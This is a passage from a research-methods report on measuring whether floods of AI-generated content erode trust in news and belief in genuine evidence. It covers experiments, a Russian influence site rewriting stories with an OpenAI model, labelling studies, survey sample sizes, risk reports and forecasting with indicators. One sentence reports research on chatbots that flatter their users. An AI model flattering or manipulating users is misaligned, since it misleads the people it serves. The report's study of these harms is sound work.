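| Reliable sources' share of news time | 50% → 55% | 50% → 42% |

Stated trust in news fell by three points in both countries. Readers in country A became more careful about weak sources and spent more time on strong ones, while readers in country B gradually spent less time on strong ones.

Trust in one news source relative to another may change slowly. In the German experiment, average trust in the newspaper and the public broadcasters fell by 0.021, and average trust in the three social platforms fell by 0.033. The gap between the two groups, about 2.4 points, widened by only 0.012, which could be chance. The evidence that readers had turned towards the newspaper came from their visits and subscriptions.

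Relative trust can also miss people who stop trusting anything, because it stays the same if trust in both kinds of source falls by ten points. Total time spent on news helps identify them, because someone who has given up on news will probably follow less of it, while someone who has become careful may follow as much as before.

Researchers need to decide which sources are reliable before they see the trust ratings. They should base this on something other than popularity, such as how often independent checkers find an outlet's reports false and how readily the outlet corrects them. They should also count news by who made it rather than where people saw it, so that time spent watching a public broadcaster's report on TikTok counts toward the broadcaster. Otherwise the move from news sites to platforms that the Reuters Institute found would look like a loss of interest in reliable sources,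 even where people were following the same journalists. Measuring reliable sources' share of news time, rather than their total visits, also helps when a war or an election raises visits to every outlet at once.

Readers' behaviour is also an ambiguous measure of trust. When Adena and colleagues asked people to explain their decision about the newsletter, 47% mentioned curiosity or novelty and 1.8% mentioned trust or credibility. People also read outlets they distrust, out of habit or to see what the other side thinks, so a rise in visits is best interpreted alongside trust ratings for the same outlet.

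Browsing records also cover only people whom researchers can track, and those people may not be typical. In the German experiment, the tracked readers rated the newspaper 2.94 on average, compared with 2.90 for everyone who took a quiz. That difference is small among loyal subscribers, but in a national panel the people who refuse tracking could well include many who have stopped trusting the news. Asking everyone who refuses the same trust questions in every wave would show how much they differ from the tracked group and whether the difference is growing.

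## Separating the effect of the flood from other causes

Suppose trust in news falls from 40% to 37% in a year when synthetic content spreads. The flood may have caused all, some or none of the fall, because several other causes can also lower trust.

### Rival causes

| Cause | How it could lower trust or agreement | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders' attacks on the media | Supporters adopt the leader's view of the press | Trust falls mainly among that party's supporters, soon after the attacks |
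| Platform changes | New ranking or payment rules change what feeds contain, with or without AI | Trust falls among one platform's users and not among others |
| Decline of news outlets | Readers lose a source they trusted and rate what is left | Trust falls most where outlets closed |
| Wars and elections | Reliable reports arrive late, and each side disputes the other's | Trust also fell in similar events before generative AI |
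| News coverage of fakes | People hear about fakes they never see | Doubt rises with coverage even where exposure stays flat |

Partisan differences in trust are older than the flood. *It's all fake news* (2025) cites research from 2018 in which conservatives were less likely than liberals to trust the news. It also suggests that people who think the news media spread misinformation may turn to AI for news instead. If so, distrust would raise exposure to synthetic content, and the two would be correlated even if the flood did not damage trust.

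*Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys of the same people with records of their online activity. Exposure to fake news was associated with lower trust in mainstream media across party lines. It was also associated with higher confidence in political institutions among moderates and conservatives, because their side was in power. A change of government could therefore reverse the apparent effect of a flood on political trust.

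Platform changes are hard to separate from the flood because some help to cause it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of what people mean by AI "slop", describes platforms paying for such content through creator programmes. If a payment rule leads to more synthetic clips and those clips cause doubt, that doubt is part of the flood's effect, and adjusting for the rule would remove it. But the same rule may also reward clickbait made without AI, whose effects should not be counted as the flood's. Other changes work against the flood, such as Pinterest's filters for AI content and TikTok's wider use of automatic labels. A monitoring team needs a dated log of these changes for each platform.

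News coverage of fakes can also affect trust. In two experiments by Thorson, coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print news. A year of headlines about deepfakes could have the same effect on people who have never seen one.

### Why single items are a poor guide

Most experiments in the earlier sections changed people's awareness of fakes or showed them a few items. The German newspaper quiz raised awareness, and the liar's dividend experiments varied one politician's reply. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) labelled a text as AI-generated for half of a probability sample of British adults. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

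Researchers can't estimate the effect of a flood by multiplying the effect of one item by the number of items. The German quiz lowered average trust in six sources by 0.037 from a level of about 1.38. If every further quiz lowered trust by the same amount, it would fall below zero, the bottom of the scale, after 38 quizzes. So the effect must shrink at some point, and researchers can find out where only with an experiment that varies the number of items.

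### Experiments that vary quantity

In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) asked 2,735 Americans to rate headlines and varied the share that were false from 17% to 83%. Their 2023 preprint of the same experiments reports 49,158 ratings, or about 18 per person, so the group with the fewest false headlines saw about three and the group with the most saw about 15.

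People who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less and became more overconfident in their own judgement. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones did not change, and neither did their average rating of how accurate the headlines were. A researcher who surveyed only trust would mistake this result for a loss of ability.

*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* found that judgements of individual headlines did change. Participants saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines, and made more and faster errors on whichever type was rarer, so after a mostly false feed people would reject more true headlines. In the researchers' model, this comes from quick intuitions that work like prior odds and partly persist. This resembles the spread of doubt in the first section's Bayesian example.

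The two results conflict on whether people come to doubt true items, the question that matters most for authentic evidence. Eighteen headlines may be too few for people to learn what share is false, though that is a guess. Both studies varied the share of material that was false, but not the share that was synthetic.

Repetition, by contrast, made both genuine and AI-generated images seem more credible than new ones in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?* (Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues, 2026). Participants viewed images of both kinds, then judged the credibility of those images mixed with new ones. The effect was stronger among people who generally rated images as less credible, according to Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*. Those people also had more room to raise their ratings, which may explain some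 of the difference.

In signal detection terms, repetition shifts response bias towards "real" for images people have seen before. A flood could therefore make people doubt unfamiliar genuine photos while growing more confident that recurring fakes are real.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, found that the more often people saw a trivia statement, the more truthful they rated it. One experiment showed statements up to nine times and another up to 27 times. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports that repetition also increases belief in fake headlines, and that the effect appears in people aged 5 to 80.

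Beliefs about political claims seem harder to shift. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) used messages from two real American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. The 1,200 participants saw identical copies of a message, versions reworded by ChatGPT, or control posts. The rewording made the vocabulary 44% more varied but barely changed the meaning.

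Neither form of repetition significantly raised belief. The reworded posts increased belief in the exact claim by 0.13 on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.29. They did make people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's story, while the identical copies had no significant effect on that perception. The difference between the two forms was too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that AI's varied wording adds to the effect of repetition. Belief in the exact claim rose more among Republicans than Democrats, but Dash and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

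Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, came closest to putting synthetic text into a live conversation. They placed 680 Americans in discussion groups of five and gave most groups one of four AI writing tools. All four tools led to longer comments and more "dislikes". With two of them, people found other participants' comments less informative and of lower quality.

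Participants also guessed who was using AI, and suspected 13.8% of the people in groups without a tool and between 38% and 44% of those in groups with one. The experiment varied access to tools, so the amount of AI text depended on how people used them. Each discussion lasted ten minutes and covered cats and dogs, oats or basic income, so the conditions were very different from a flood of war videos.

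Synthetic images can change how people see genuine ones without making them doubt that the images are authentic. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), participants who had first seen job candidates with AI-generated faces rated later candidates, shown in real photographs, as less hireable and less trustworthy than other participants did from the same photographs. The AI faces were much more attractive, averaging 5.75 out of 7 against 2.99 for the real ones, so contrast is the likely explanation. If a feed experiment asked only whether people trusted a photo, researchers could mistake this contrast effect for suspicion that the photo was fake.

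There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly changes the share of synthetic posts in people's feeds.

### More propaganda, unknown audience

Field evidence shows more clearly that AI increases supply. DC Weekly, a website run as part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected its 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site mostly copied stories from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. Instructions left in the published text show that it then began rewriting stories with an OpenAI model.

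Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's earlier, busier months. Wack and colleagues used those months as the baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with the slump would have exaggerated the rise. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave any news site more to write about, and the researchers can't rule out other changes inside the operation.

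They then had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from before and after the switch. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods, and the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones. The effect on the public depends on three factors:

- Total influence = articles × readers per article × effect per reader

The study measured the change in the number of articles and used a survey to test their effect per reader, but it had no readership figures. If the number of readers per article held steady, influence rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. If total readership stayed the same, articles had on average about 42% as many readers as before, and influence did not rise.

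*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) finds similar traces, including leaked prompts and repeated wording, in French articles attributed to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, but these are also evidence about production. The people who make or fight such material don't always see deception as its purpose. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda*, and Taiwanese defenders described efforts to distort how common a narrative appears online. This fits the rise in perceived agreement that Dash and colleagues found. A survey on floods should therefore ask people both whether they hold a belief and what share of the public they think holds it.

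### Four designs

| Design | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised feeds | People whose feeds contain more synthetic posts and people whose feeds contain fewer | What one person sees does not affect the others |
| Staggered introduction | Places or platforms that get a generator or a label early and those that get it later | Both would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
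| Event study | The weeks just before and just after a sudden surge | Nothing else that affects the indicator changed in those weeks |
| Comparison series | An indicator that the flood should affect and one that it should not | Other causes move both equally |

A browser extension could replace a random share of the posts in volunteers' feeds. The experiment should keep the feed the same length and vary synthetic and false content separately, since a fall in trust might come from either. It should also vary what participants are told about the share of synthetic posts. For example, telling some participants that 30% of posts are synthetic when they see only 5% would separate the effect of awareness from the effect of quantity. Measurement should start after a warm-up, because participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* became less suspicious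 after a few images.

Random assignment rules out other causes, but it can't reproduce harm that works through institutions. Changing the feeds of 2,000 volunteers will not overload a country's fact-checkers or encourage a politician to claim that a real recording is fake.

**Staggered introduction.** The calculation compares two changes:

- Effect = (change where the measure arrived) − (change where it did not)

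If acceptance of authentic clips falls by four points in Germany and by three in Britain, the estimated effect in Germany is a fall of one point. Generators are difficult to study this way because people in one country watch clips made in another. Studying the addition of a new language may work better. If a video generator adds Slovak speech a year after Polish, convincing Slovak clips should arrive later.

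Labels have clearer dates, although the EU phased in its labelling duty. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left the transparency duties in place. According to the law firm Cobalt, new generative systems have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. Content already in circulation before August needs no mark. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that a ban on intimate deepfakes also took effect on 2 December.

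A study that treated August as the only start date would count four months of partial marking as full treatment. Every member state also started at the same time, so the comparison group has to come from outside the EU, though platforms there may choose to show the same labels. A technical mark can affect viewers only once a platform displays it.

Labelling synthetic content is also a poor substitute for changing how much of it people see. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which tested 11,044 people, labels lowered belief in posts even when the claims were true, and labelling only some of the images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Labelling is usually partial, since only about a sixth of the AI-made misinformation in the SIMODS sample carried a visible label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan designed a preregistered experiment to study the same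 spillover onto unlabelled content in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*.

An event study works best when the surge in synthetic content has a cause unrelated to the news, such as the free release of a video generator in a quiet week. The war in Iran is a weaker case. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) describes Iranian state actors flooding social media with AI-made images and video that exaggerated the country's military strength, but the surge came with the war, which could lower trust and divide opinion by itself.

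If a survey happens to be in the field when the surge starts, researchers can compare people interviewed just before and just after it. They can then repeat the comparison for ordinary weeks. If the survey measure falls as much in five of 50 ordinary weeks as it did after the surge, that fall is weak evidence that the surge had an effect.

A platform's rules can provide a comparison series, as *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) shows. Google's AI summaries may draw on most Reddit communities but not on those for adult content, although ordinary search lists both. After the summaries were introduced, daily comments in the eligible communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones. The estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the summaries and that users did not switch between them.

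A study of a flood of synthetic video might use belief in authentic written transcripts as its comparison. If acceptance of genuine clips falls from 80% to 72% while acceptance of transcripts falls from 78% to 75%, the estimated effect of the flood is five points, the difference between the two declines. If doubt about video has spread to text, the flood also caused some of the three-point fall for transcripts, and five points is too low.

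### How many people a survey needs

The smallest change that two separate surveys can reliably detect is:

- Detectable change = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people who give the answer, n is the number of people in each survey, and 2.8 is the multiplier for an 80% chance of detection, as in the yearly experiment on the liar's dividend. The table starts from p = 50% and gives the results in percentage points.

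| People per survey | Two simple random samples | With a design effect of 1.5 | Same people both times | With a comparison country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 40,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Pollsters weight answers to make a sample resemble the population, which increases the sampling error. With a design effect of 1.5, 1,000 interviews give about the same precision as 667 from a simple random sample. Interviewing the same people twice makes the estimate more precise because much of the variation between them cancels out. The column assumes a correlation of 0.6 between their two answers. Adding a comparison country makes the estimate less precise because it adds the error of two more surveys.

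A fall of 0.1 standard deviations, the larger of the two figures from the German quiz, is about four points when half the public trusts the news. Two surveys of 1,000 people each would detect a fall that size only 43% of the time. Larger samples would detect it more often, but they would not help separate the flood's effect from other causes. If a leader's attacks on the press lowered trust by three points, a survey of a million people would measure the fall very precisely but not show what caused it.

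### Estimating recovery after a surge

Recovery starts when exposure falls, so researchers need exposure data to date the end of a surge. News coverage may stop weeks earlier or later. For each survey after that date, they subtract the indicator's actual value from its expected value, which they can take from a comparison series. They can then fit a curve to the gaps:

- Gap after t weeks = L + (G − L) × 2^(−t ÷ h)

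G is the gap when the surge ends, L is the permanent loss, and h is the half-life, the number of weeks the temporary loss takes to halve. With G = 8 points, L = 2 and h = 4, the gap is 5 points after four weeks, 3.5 after eight and 2.75 after twelve.

A common shortcut is to declare recovery when the gap is no longer statistically significant, but this can make a country look more resilient when the survey is smaller. If the expected value comes from an earlier survey of the same size, a gap has to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant with 1,000 people per survey, and about 1.4 points with 10,000. With 1,000 people, a team would announce recovery at week eight with 3.5 points still missing, whereas with 10,000 it would correctly find that the indicator never fully returned.

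It is safer to choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and to declare recovery only when the whole 95% interval lies inside it. Surveys also have to continue long enough. Full recovery with a half-life of 5.9 weeks would produce gaps of 5 points at week four and 3.1 at week eight, almost the same as in the example above. By week 24 the gap would be 0.5 points with full recovery and 2.1 in the example, a difference that large surveys could detect.

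The effects of these mechanisms probably fade at different speeds. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a longitudinal study of repetition, explains why the effect of repetition on belief should weaken with time, as statements become less familiar and less easy to process. False beliefs that came from repetition should then fade if the repetition stops. A habit of doubting genuine footage may last longer, especially if people continue to see fakes. A single recovery curve for both effects would hide this difference.

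### What a null result would show

In their sceptical review, Simon and Altay argue that extra supply barely raises exposure, and that the exposure it does create changes few minds. Some evidence supports the second claim. Higher shares of false news left discernment unchanged but lowered trust in news, and repeated political claims raised perceived agreement without significantly raising belief. The evidence therefore favours the sceptics on beliefs more than on trust. Sacha Altay also worked on the experiment in which trust fell.

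These experiments can't test the first half, because the researchers made people look at the material. A sceptic can accept every result and still argue that few people would have chosen to look at it.

National surveys avoid that problem but often lack a measure of exposure. Pew's series on agreement about basic facts is flat, for example, but nobody knows how much synthetic content its respondents had seen. If exposure barely rose, both the sceptics and their critics would expect a flat line.

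With exposure data, a null result can rule out specific sensitivities. Suppose exposure rises by four points and acceptance of authentic clips stays at 50%. With 1,000 people per survey, the 95% interval for the change in acceptance is about ±4.4 points, which rules out a sensitivity above 1.1 points of acceptance lost per point of exposure. That would exclude the value of 2 in the first section's example but not a value of 1, at which a rise in exposure from 4% to 20% would lower acceptance by 16 points if the relationship stayed linear. With 10,000 people per survey, the limit falls to about 0.35.

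Fact-checkers' workload and the use of false denials in court can get worse while survey answers stay the same, so even a precise null result for public opinion would not cover them. The sceptics' main objection, that demand limits exposure, needs a different test, which DC Weekly could provide. The objection would hold for that site if its total readership stayed flat when its output rose 2.4 times, and fail if readership rose in step with output.

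## Choosing a set of indicators and using it in risk forecasts

Survey answers, fact-checkers' workload and false denials can change separately, so a monitoring programme needs several indicators, and few teams can afford them all. The table scores seven indicators from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) on six criteria:

- Volume: the indicator moves when the quantity of synthetic content rises, even if single items get no more convincing.
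- Specificity: it stays still when something other than synthetic content changes.
- Lead time: it moves before most of the damage happens.
- Cost: a small team could afford to repeat it.
- Baseline: comparable figures exist from earlier years.
- Resistance: platforms, politicians and campaigners would struggle to move the figure on purpose.

| Indicator | Volume | Specificity | Lead time | Cost | Baseline | Resistance |
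|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, weighted by views | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Belief in authentic evidence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Liar's dividend | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Verification delay | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Partisan belief gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Stated trust in news | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reader behaviour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

These scores are judgements, and another researcher might reasonably move several of them by a point.

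Exposure does well on the first three criteria because it is the shock itself. It is expensive to measure because fact-checkers have to rate about 12,000 posts for each SIMODS wave. Detectors would be cheaper but less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a study in which detection tools performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets.

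The liar's dividend scores 1 for volume because it depends more on awareness of fakes than on exposure to them. Verification delay is easy to record but also easy to distort, for example by sending a verification desk large numbers of worthless requests. Stated trust scores 1 for resistance because a party leader's attacks on the press can lower it within weeks.

Stated trust and the partisan belief gap have the longest histories of the indicators, but they also respond to the most causes other than synthetic content. Belief in authentic evidence is much closer to what a flood is supposed to damage, but nobody has tracked it. A team with a small budget should therefore start that survey first, even with a modest sample, because it can't collect past years' answers later. Questions about recent events would add a few minutes per respondent and let the team measure the partisan belief gap too.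 Fact-checking desks can log their own delays, and the Reuters Institute already asks about trust in 48 markets. The liar's dividend experiment needs 12,000 people each time, so running it every second or third year may be enough.

The order in which the indicators change is also evidence of whether the volume of synthetic content is causing the damage. If it is, exposure should rise first, then the load on verifiers, and only later should people reject authentic evidence more often or know less about recent events. A fall in trust that starts before exposure rises probably has another cause.

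### What the national indices leave out

Several organisations already publish country scores that look like measures of epistemic resilience.

| Index | What goes into it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst's resilience framework | Polarisation, populist communication, trust in news, strength of public broadcasting, shared audiences, size of the advertising market, social media use | What people believe, how fast anyone verifies claims, and any observed shock |
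| Media Literacy Index | Press freedom, school test results, university education, trust in other people, online participation in public affairs | Adults' actual ability to judge content, and exposure to synthetic content |
| OECD Truth Quest | Answers from 40,765 people in 21 countries who judged content in an online game | Exposure, verification, the liar's dividend, and change over time |

The framework by Humprecht and colleagues and the Media Literacy Index, published by the Open Society Institute in Sofia, both measure conditions that should help a country resist falsehoods. These conditions change slowly, so such indices are better for choosing which countries to watch than for detecting damage. For example, the school results in the Media Literacy Index come from international tests of 15-year-olds held only every few years. That part of a country's score would not change even if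 synthetic content confused every adult there this spring.

Truth Quest, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran for a 2024 paper, is the only one of the three that tests people directly. It included items written by AI and by humans, and people judged the content correctly 60% of the time on average. If half the items are true, a country that accepts 80% of true items and rejects 40% of false ones would score 60%, as would a country that accepts 40% of true items and rejects 80% of false ones. Only the second country rejects most true items, which is the problem that worries people about floods. Truth Quest could become an indicator if the OECD repeated it with some of the same items and published the rates for true and false items separately.

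### Why a single score hides opposite movements

Adding indicators together repeats this problem on a larger scale. Suppose a government publishes a resilience score that is the plain average of four percentages:

| Component | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips that viewers recognise | 60 | 75 |
| Authentic clips that viewers accept | 80 | 65 |
| Recent facts that people know | 50 | 42 |
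| Disputed claims that checkers settle within two days | 40 | 48 |
| Average | 57.5 | 57.5 |

Although the score is flat, viewers have become more suspicious of everything. Their discernment is about 1.1 in both years, so they recognise more fakes only because they call more clips fake, and they now reject over a third of the authentic ones. They also know less about recent events, but the checkers have become faster.

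The choice of weights can determine whether the score rises or falls on the same data. If recognising fakes counts for 40% and the other components for 20% each, the score rises from 58 to 61. If accepting authentic clips counts for 40% instead, it falls from 62 to 59. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so a government that sets the weights after seeing the results can pick ones that show success.

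The Media Literacy Index standardises its data to score countries against one another, so a country's score can fall because others improved. These scores work for ranking countries but are misleading as a record of one country over time.

Forecasters need the separate indicators, though a composite is useful for press coverage because newspapers will report one number but not seven. The scoring table above has no column of totals because stated trust and belief in authentic evidence would both total 12 points, although they are useful for entirely different things.

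### How risk reports describe the danger

The best-known ranking of epistemic harm against other dangers comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). Its survey of over 1,300 experts and leaders ran in August and September 2025, and the results put "misinformation and disinformation" high on every list:

| What respondents did | Place of misinformation and disinformation |
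|---|---|
| Picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 | Fifth, with 7% of respondents |
| Rated the severity of 33 risks over two years, from 1 to 7 | Second |
| Rated the severity of the same risks over ten years | Fourth |

None of these figures is a probability. The 7% is the share of respondents who picked misinformation ahead of 32 other risks. A respondent who thought a misinformation crisis 60% likely and a trade war 65% likely would have picked the trade war. The severity ranking is based on a simple average of 1,105 people's ratings, and the preface states that the report doesn't offer predictions.

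A risk's rank can also change because concern about other risks changes. The World Economic Forum explains that misinformation slipped to second place on the two-year list because geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar weapons, climbed eight places in a year of trade disputes. The slip is therefore not good news about the information environment. A stable rank can also hide change. *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* (Elsner, 2026) reports that polarisation is the only risk to have stayed in the top ten for both time horizons for five years, but it could have stayed there whether the gap in factual beliefs had widened or narrowed.

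Concern doesn't follow vulnerability closely either. In a separate World Economic Forum survey of 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, Czech respondents ranked misinformation as the top threat to their country. Misinformation also made the top five in Denmark and Finland, although Humprecht and colleagues placed the Northern European countries in their resilient group. Danish and Finnish executives may worry more because they are better informed or because Russia is close, but in either case their answers measure alertness rather than vulnerability.

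The forum's definition of the risk is more useful than its rankings. It covers persistent false information that spreads widely, "shifting public opinion in a significant way towards distrust in facts and authority". Researchers can measure both the spread and the distrust. But the definition requires a shift in opinion, so a flood of false content that people ignored would not count. It also groups distrust of facts with distrust of authority, even though someone who stops believing a dishonest government may know more than before.

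The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about present harm. It found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective than human-written content. One reason it gives is that distributing content often costs more than making it, which is Simon and Altay's bottleneck in economic terms. It also cites an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated.

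That 1% is not directly comparable with the SIMODS finding that AI-made items were 24% of the misinformation on TikTok. The 1% is a share of flagged content, whereas SIMODS weights its sample by views and covers only five contentious topics. SIMODS also found 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. Reading the two numbers as growth from 1% to 24% would be a serious mistake, and so would using the 1% as a current figure for video platforms.

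Supply estimates need the same care. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. The estimate could serve as a baseline for text, which SIMODS leaves out. But it counts published articles whether or not anyone reads them, and an article partly written by AI may be accurate.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names three dangers: epistemic erosion (the gradual weakening of a society's ability to tell truth from falsehood), the liar's dividend, and "synthetic consensus" (AI content that simulates broad agreement). One passage refers to documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but a later one describes experts disagreeing about whether AI interference explains such cases. The later passage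 cites 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over a year, roughly two per country, but does not give the number of people who saw them.

Its section on evidence gaps is franker. The panel's members write that existing evidence consists of snapshots, such as case studies and engagement figures, and doesn't show cumulative change over time. That describes the field well. According to a United Nations (2026) press release, the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, which may be too soon for anyone to have filled the gap.

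### Accounts of slow, accumulating risk

Some writers think gradual erosion could end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster, with an accumulative one. In the second, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and networks of trust until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts epistemic erosion in the same accumulative category, along with concentrated power and mass unemployment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote as early as 2002 about slow disasters in which near-term choices decide the outcome.

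The final collapse in this story is almost impossible to forecast from data, because it has no precedent. Kasirzadeh also leaves the critical thresholds unset, and suggests only that risk assessment, historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring would inform them. But researchers can test the middle of the story. If disruptions accumulate, each new flood should do more damage than an earlier one of the same size, and recovery should take longer.

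Suppose that in a country's first surge, acceptance falls two points for each extra point of exposure and takes ten weeks to recover. If Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is right, in the next surge it would fall about three points per point of exposure and take about fifteen weeks to recover. If people adapt, as the sceptics expect, it might fall only one point and recover in five weeks. Two surges can't show which view is right, because a surge during a war differs from one during an election, but five or six in several countries might. Sensitivity and recovery time are therefore more useful to a forecaster than the level of any indicator.

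Here is how the main claims in these reports translate into measurements:

| Claim | Measurable version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| False information shifts opinion towards distrust in facts (World Economic Forum) | Acceptance of authentic evidence falls as exposure rises | A repeated survey, and a definition of a "significant" shift |
| AI-made content is a small part of misleading content (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Synthetic share of a sample weighted by views | Comparable samples from more than one date |
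| People get worse at telling truth from falsehood (United Nations) | Discernment falls on a fixed set of unpublished items | A first wave |
| AI simulates public agreement (United Nations) | People overestimate how many others hold a view that synthetic posts promote | A baseline from before the posts |
| Small disruptions weaken resilience (Kasirzadeh) | Sensitivity and recovery time worsen from one surge to the next | Several measured surges |
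| A trigger then causes irreversible collapse (Kasirzadeh) | None | A threshold, and any past case |

Some dangers would escape all of these measurements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research has shifted from misleading content broadcast at scale towards subtler influence, such as chatbots that flatter their users. Samples of public posts don't include private conversations. Seger's crisis scenarios, which led to seven areas where Britain could intervene, can help find such gaps, but they don't provide probabilities.

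### Updating a forecast when an indicator moves

An indicator should change a forecast by an amount that depends on how often it moves when nothing is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a society is degrading, meaning that over the next three years its people will know substantially less about major events and won't recover. An indicator has just crossed a threshold that the forecaster set in advance. If the indicator crosses in 60% of degrading societies and in 30% of others, the calculation is:

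1. Likelihood ratio = 60% ÷ 30% = 2
2. Prior odds = 10 ÷ 90 = 1 to 9
3. Posterior odds = 2 × 1 to 9 = 2 to 9
4. Posterior probability = 2 ÷ 11 = about 18%

These probabilities are invented. No validated ones exist, because nobody has measured the same indicator in societies that degraded and in societies that didn't.

The alarm goes off in most degrading societies, but the result is small because it also goes off in almost a third of healthy ones. Healthy societies are nine times as common, so out of 1,000 societies, 60 degrading ones and 270 healthy ones would set off the alarm.

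An indicator that doesn't cross its threshold is also evidence. The likelihood ratio is then 40% ÷ 70%, or about 0.57, which lowers the 10% probability to 6%.

With two indicators, the forecaster can multiply the ratios only if the indicators are independent within each group of societies. If both cross, the combined ratio is 4 and the probability rises to about 31%. But two questions in the same survey, or trust in news and trust in television, tend to move together. Suppose that when the first indicator has crossed, the second also crosses in 80% of degrading societies and 60% of others. The second then contributes a ratio of only 1.33, and the combined ratio is 2.67:

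| Result | Independent indicators | Correlated indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Both cross | 31% | 23% |
| One crosses | 11% | 10% |
| Neither crosses | 3.5% | 5% |

If the second indicator crossed its threshold whenever the first did, adding it would leave the probability at 18%. This is a reason to combine indicators of different types, such as a survey of authentic clips and a log from a fact-checking desk, rather than use five survey questions about trust.

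Repeated readings of one indicator are also correlated. Four yearly crossings in a row do not justify a ratio of 16, which would raise the forecast to 64%, because a change of survey company could cause all four. Reports can be correlated too. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and co-chairs the United Nations panel, which cites that report, so agreement between the two should count for less than agreement between independent sources.

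Better data would help, but the estimate could still be imprecise. If researchers eventually studied ten societies that had degraded and ten that hadn't, and the indicator crossed its threshold in six of the first group and three of the second, the estimated ratio would again be 2, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.9. With the 10% prior, that interval gives a posterior between 7% and 39%. A forecaster should report the range, or at least avoid giving the posterior as "18.2%".

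The definition of the outcome also needs to exclude the indicator. If "degrading" partly means that trust in news has fallen, then a fall in trust will predict degradation partly by definition, which doesn't show that trust is a useful indicator.

### Early-warning statistics

Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is about to tip from one state into another, as when a clear lake suddenly turns murky. As such a system loses stability, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so its fluctuations get larger and each measurement looks more like the one before. The weakened society Kasirzadeh describes, which collapses after a modest shock, is such a system, so it makes sense to look for the same signs in epistemic indicators.

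The simplest model treats the indicator's distance from its normal level, x, as something that shrinks by a constant factor each week while new shocks arrive:

- x(next week) = φ × x(this week) + new shock
- Variance of x = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − φ²)

When φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears in a week, but when φ is 0.9, that takes between six and seven weeks. If the weekly shocks have a standard deviation of one point, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance from 1.3 to 5.3.

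Yearly surveys can't show this. A week-to-week correlation of 0.9 shrinks to 0.004 after 52 weeks, so each reading is practically unrelated to the last in both the stable and the fragile society. The variance does differ between the two, but a few readings give a very poor estimate of it. With ten yearly surveys, five before the change and five after, the measured variance would have to rise more than sixfold to be significant at the usual 5% level. A real fourfold rise would pass that test only about a third of the time.

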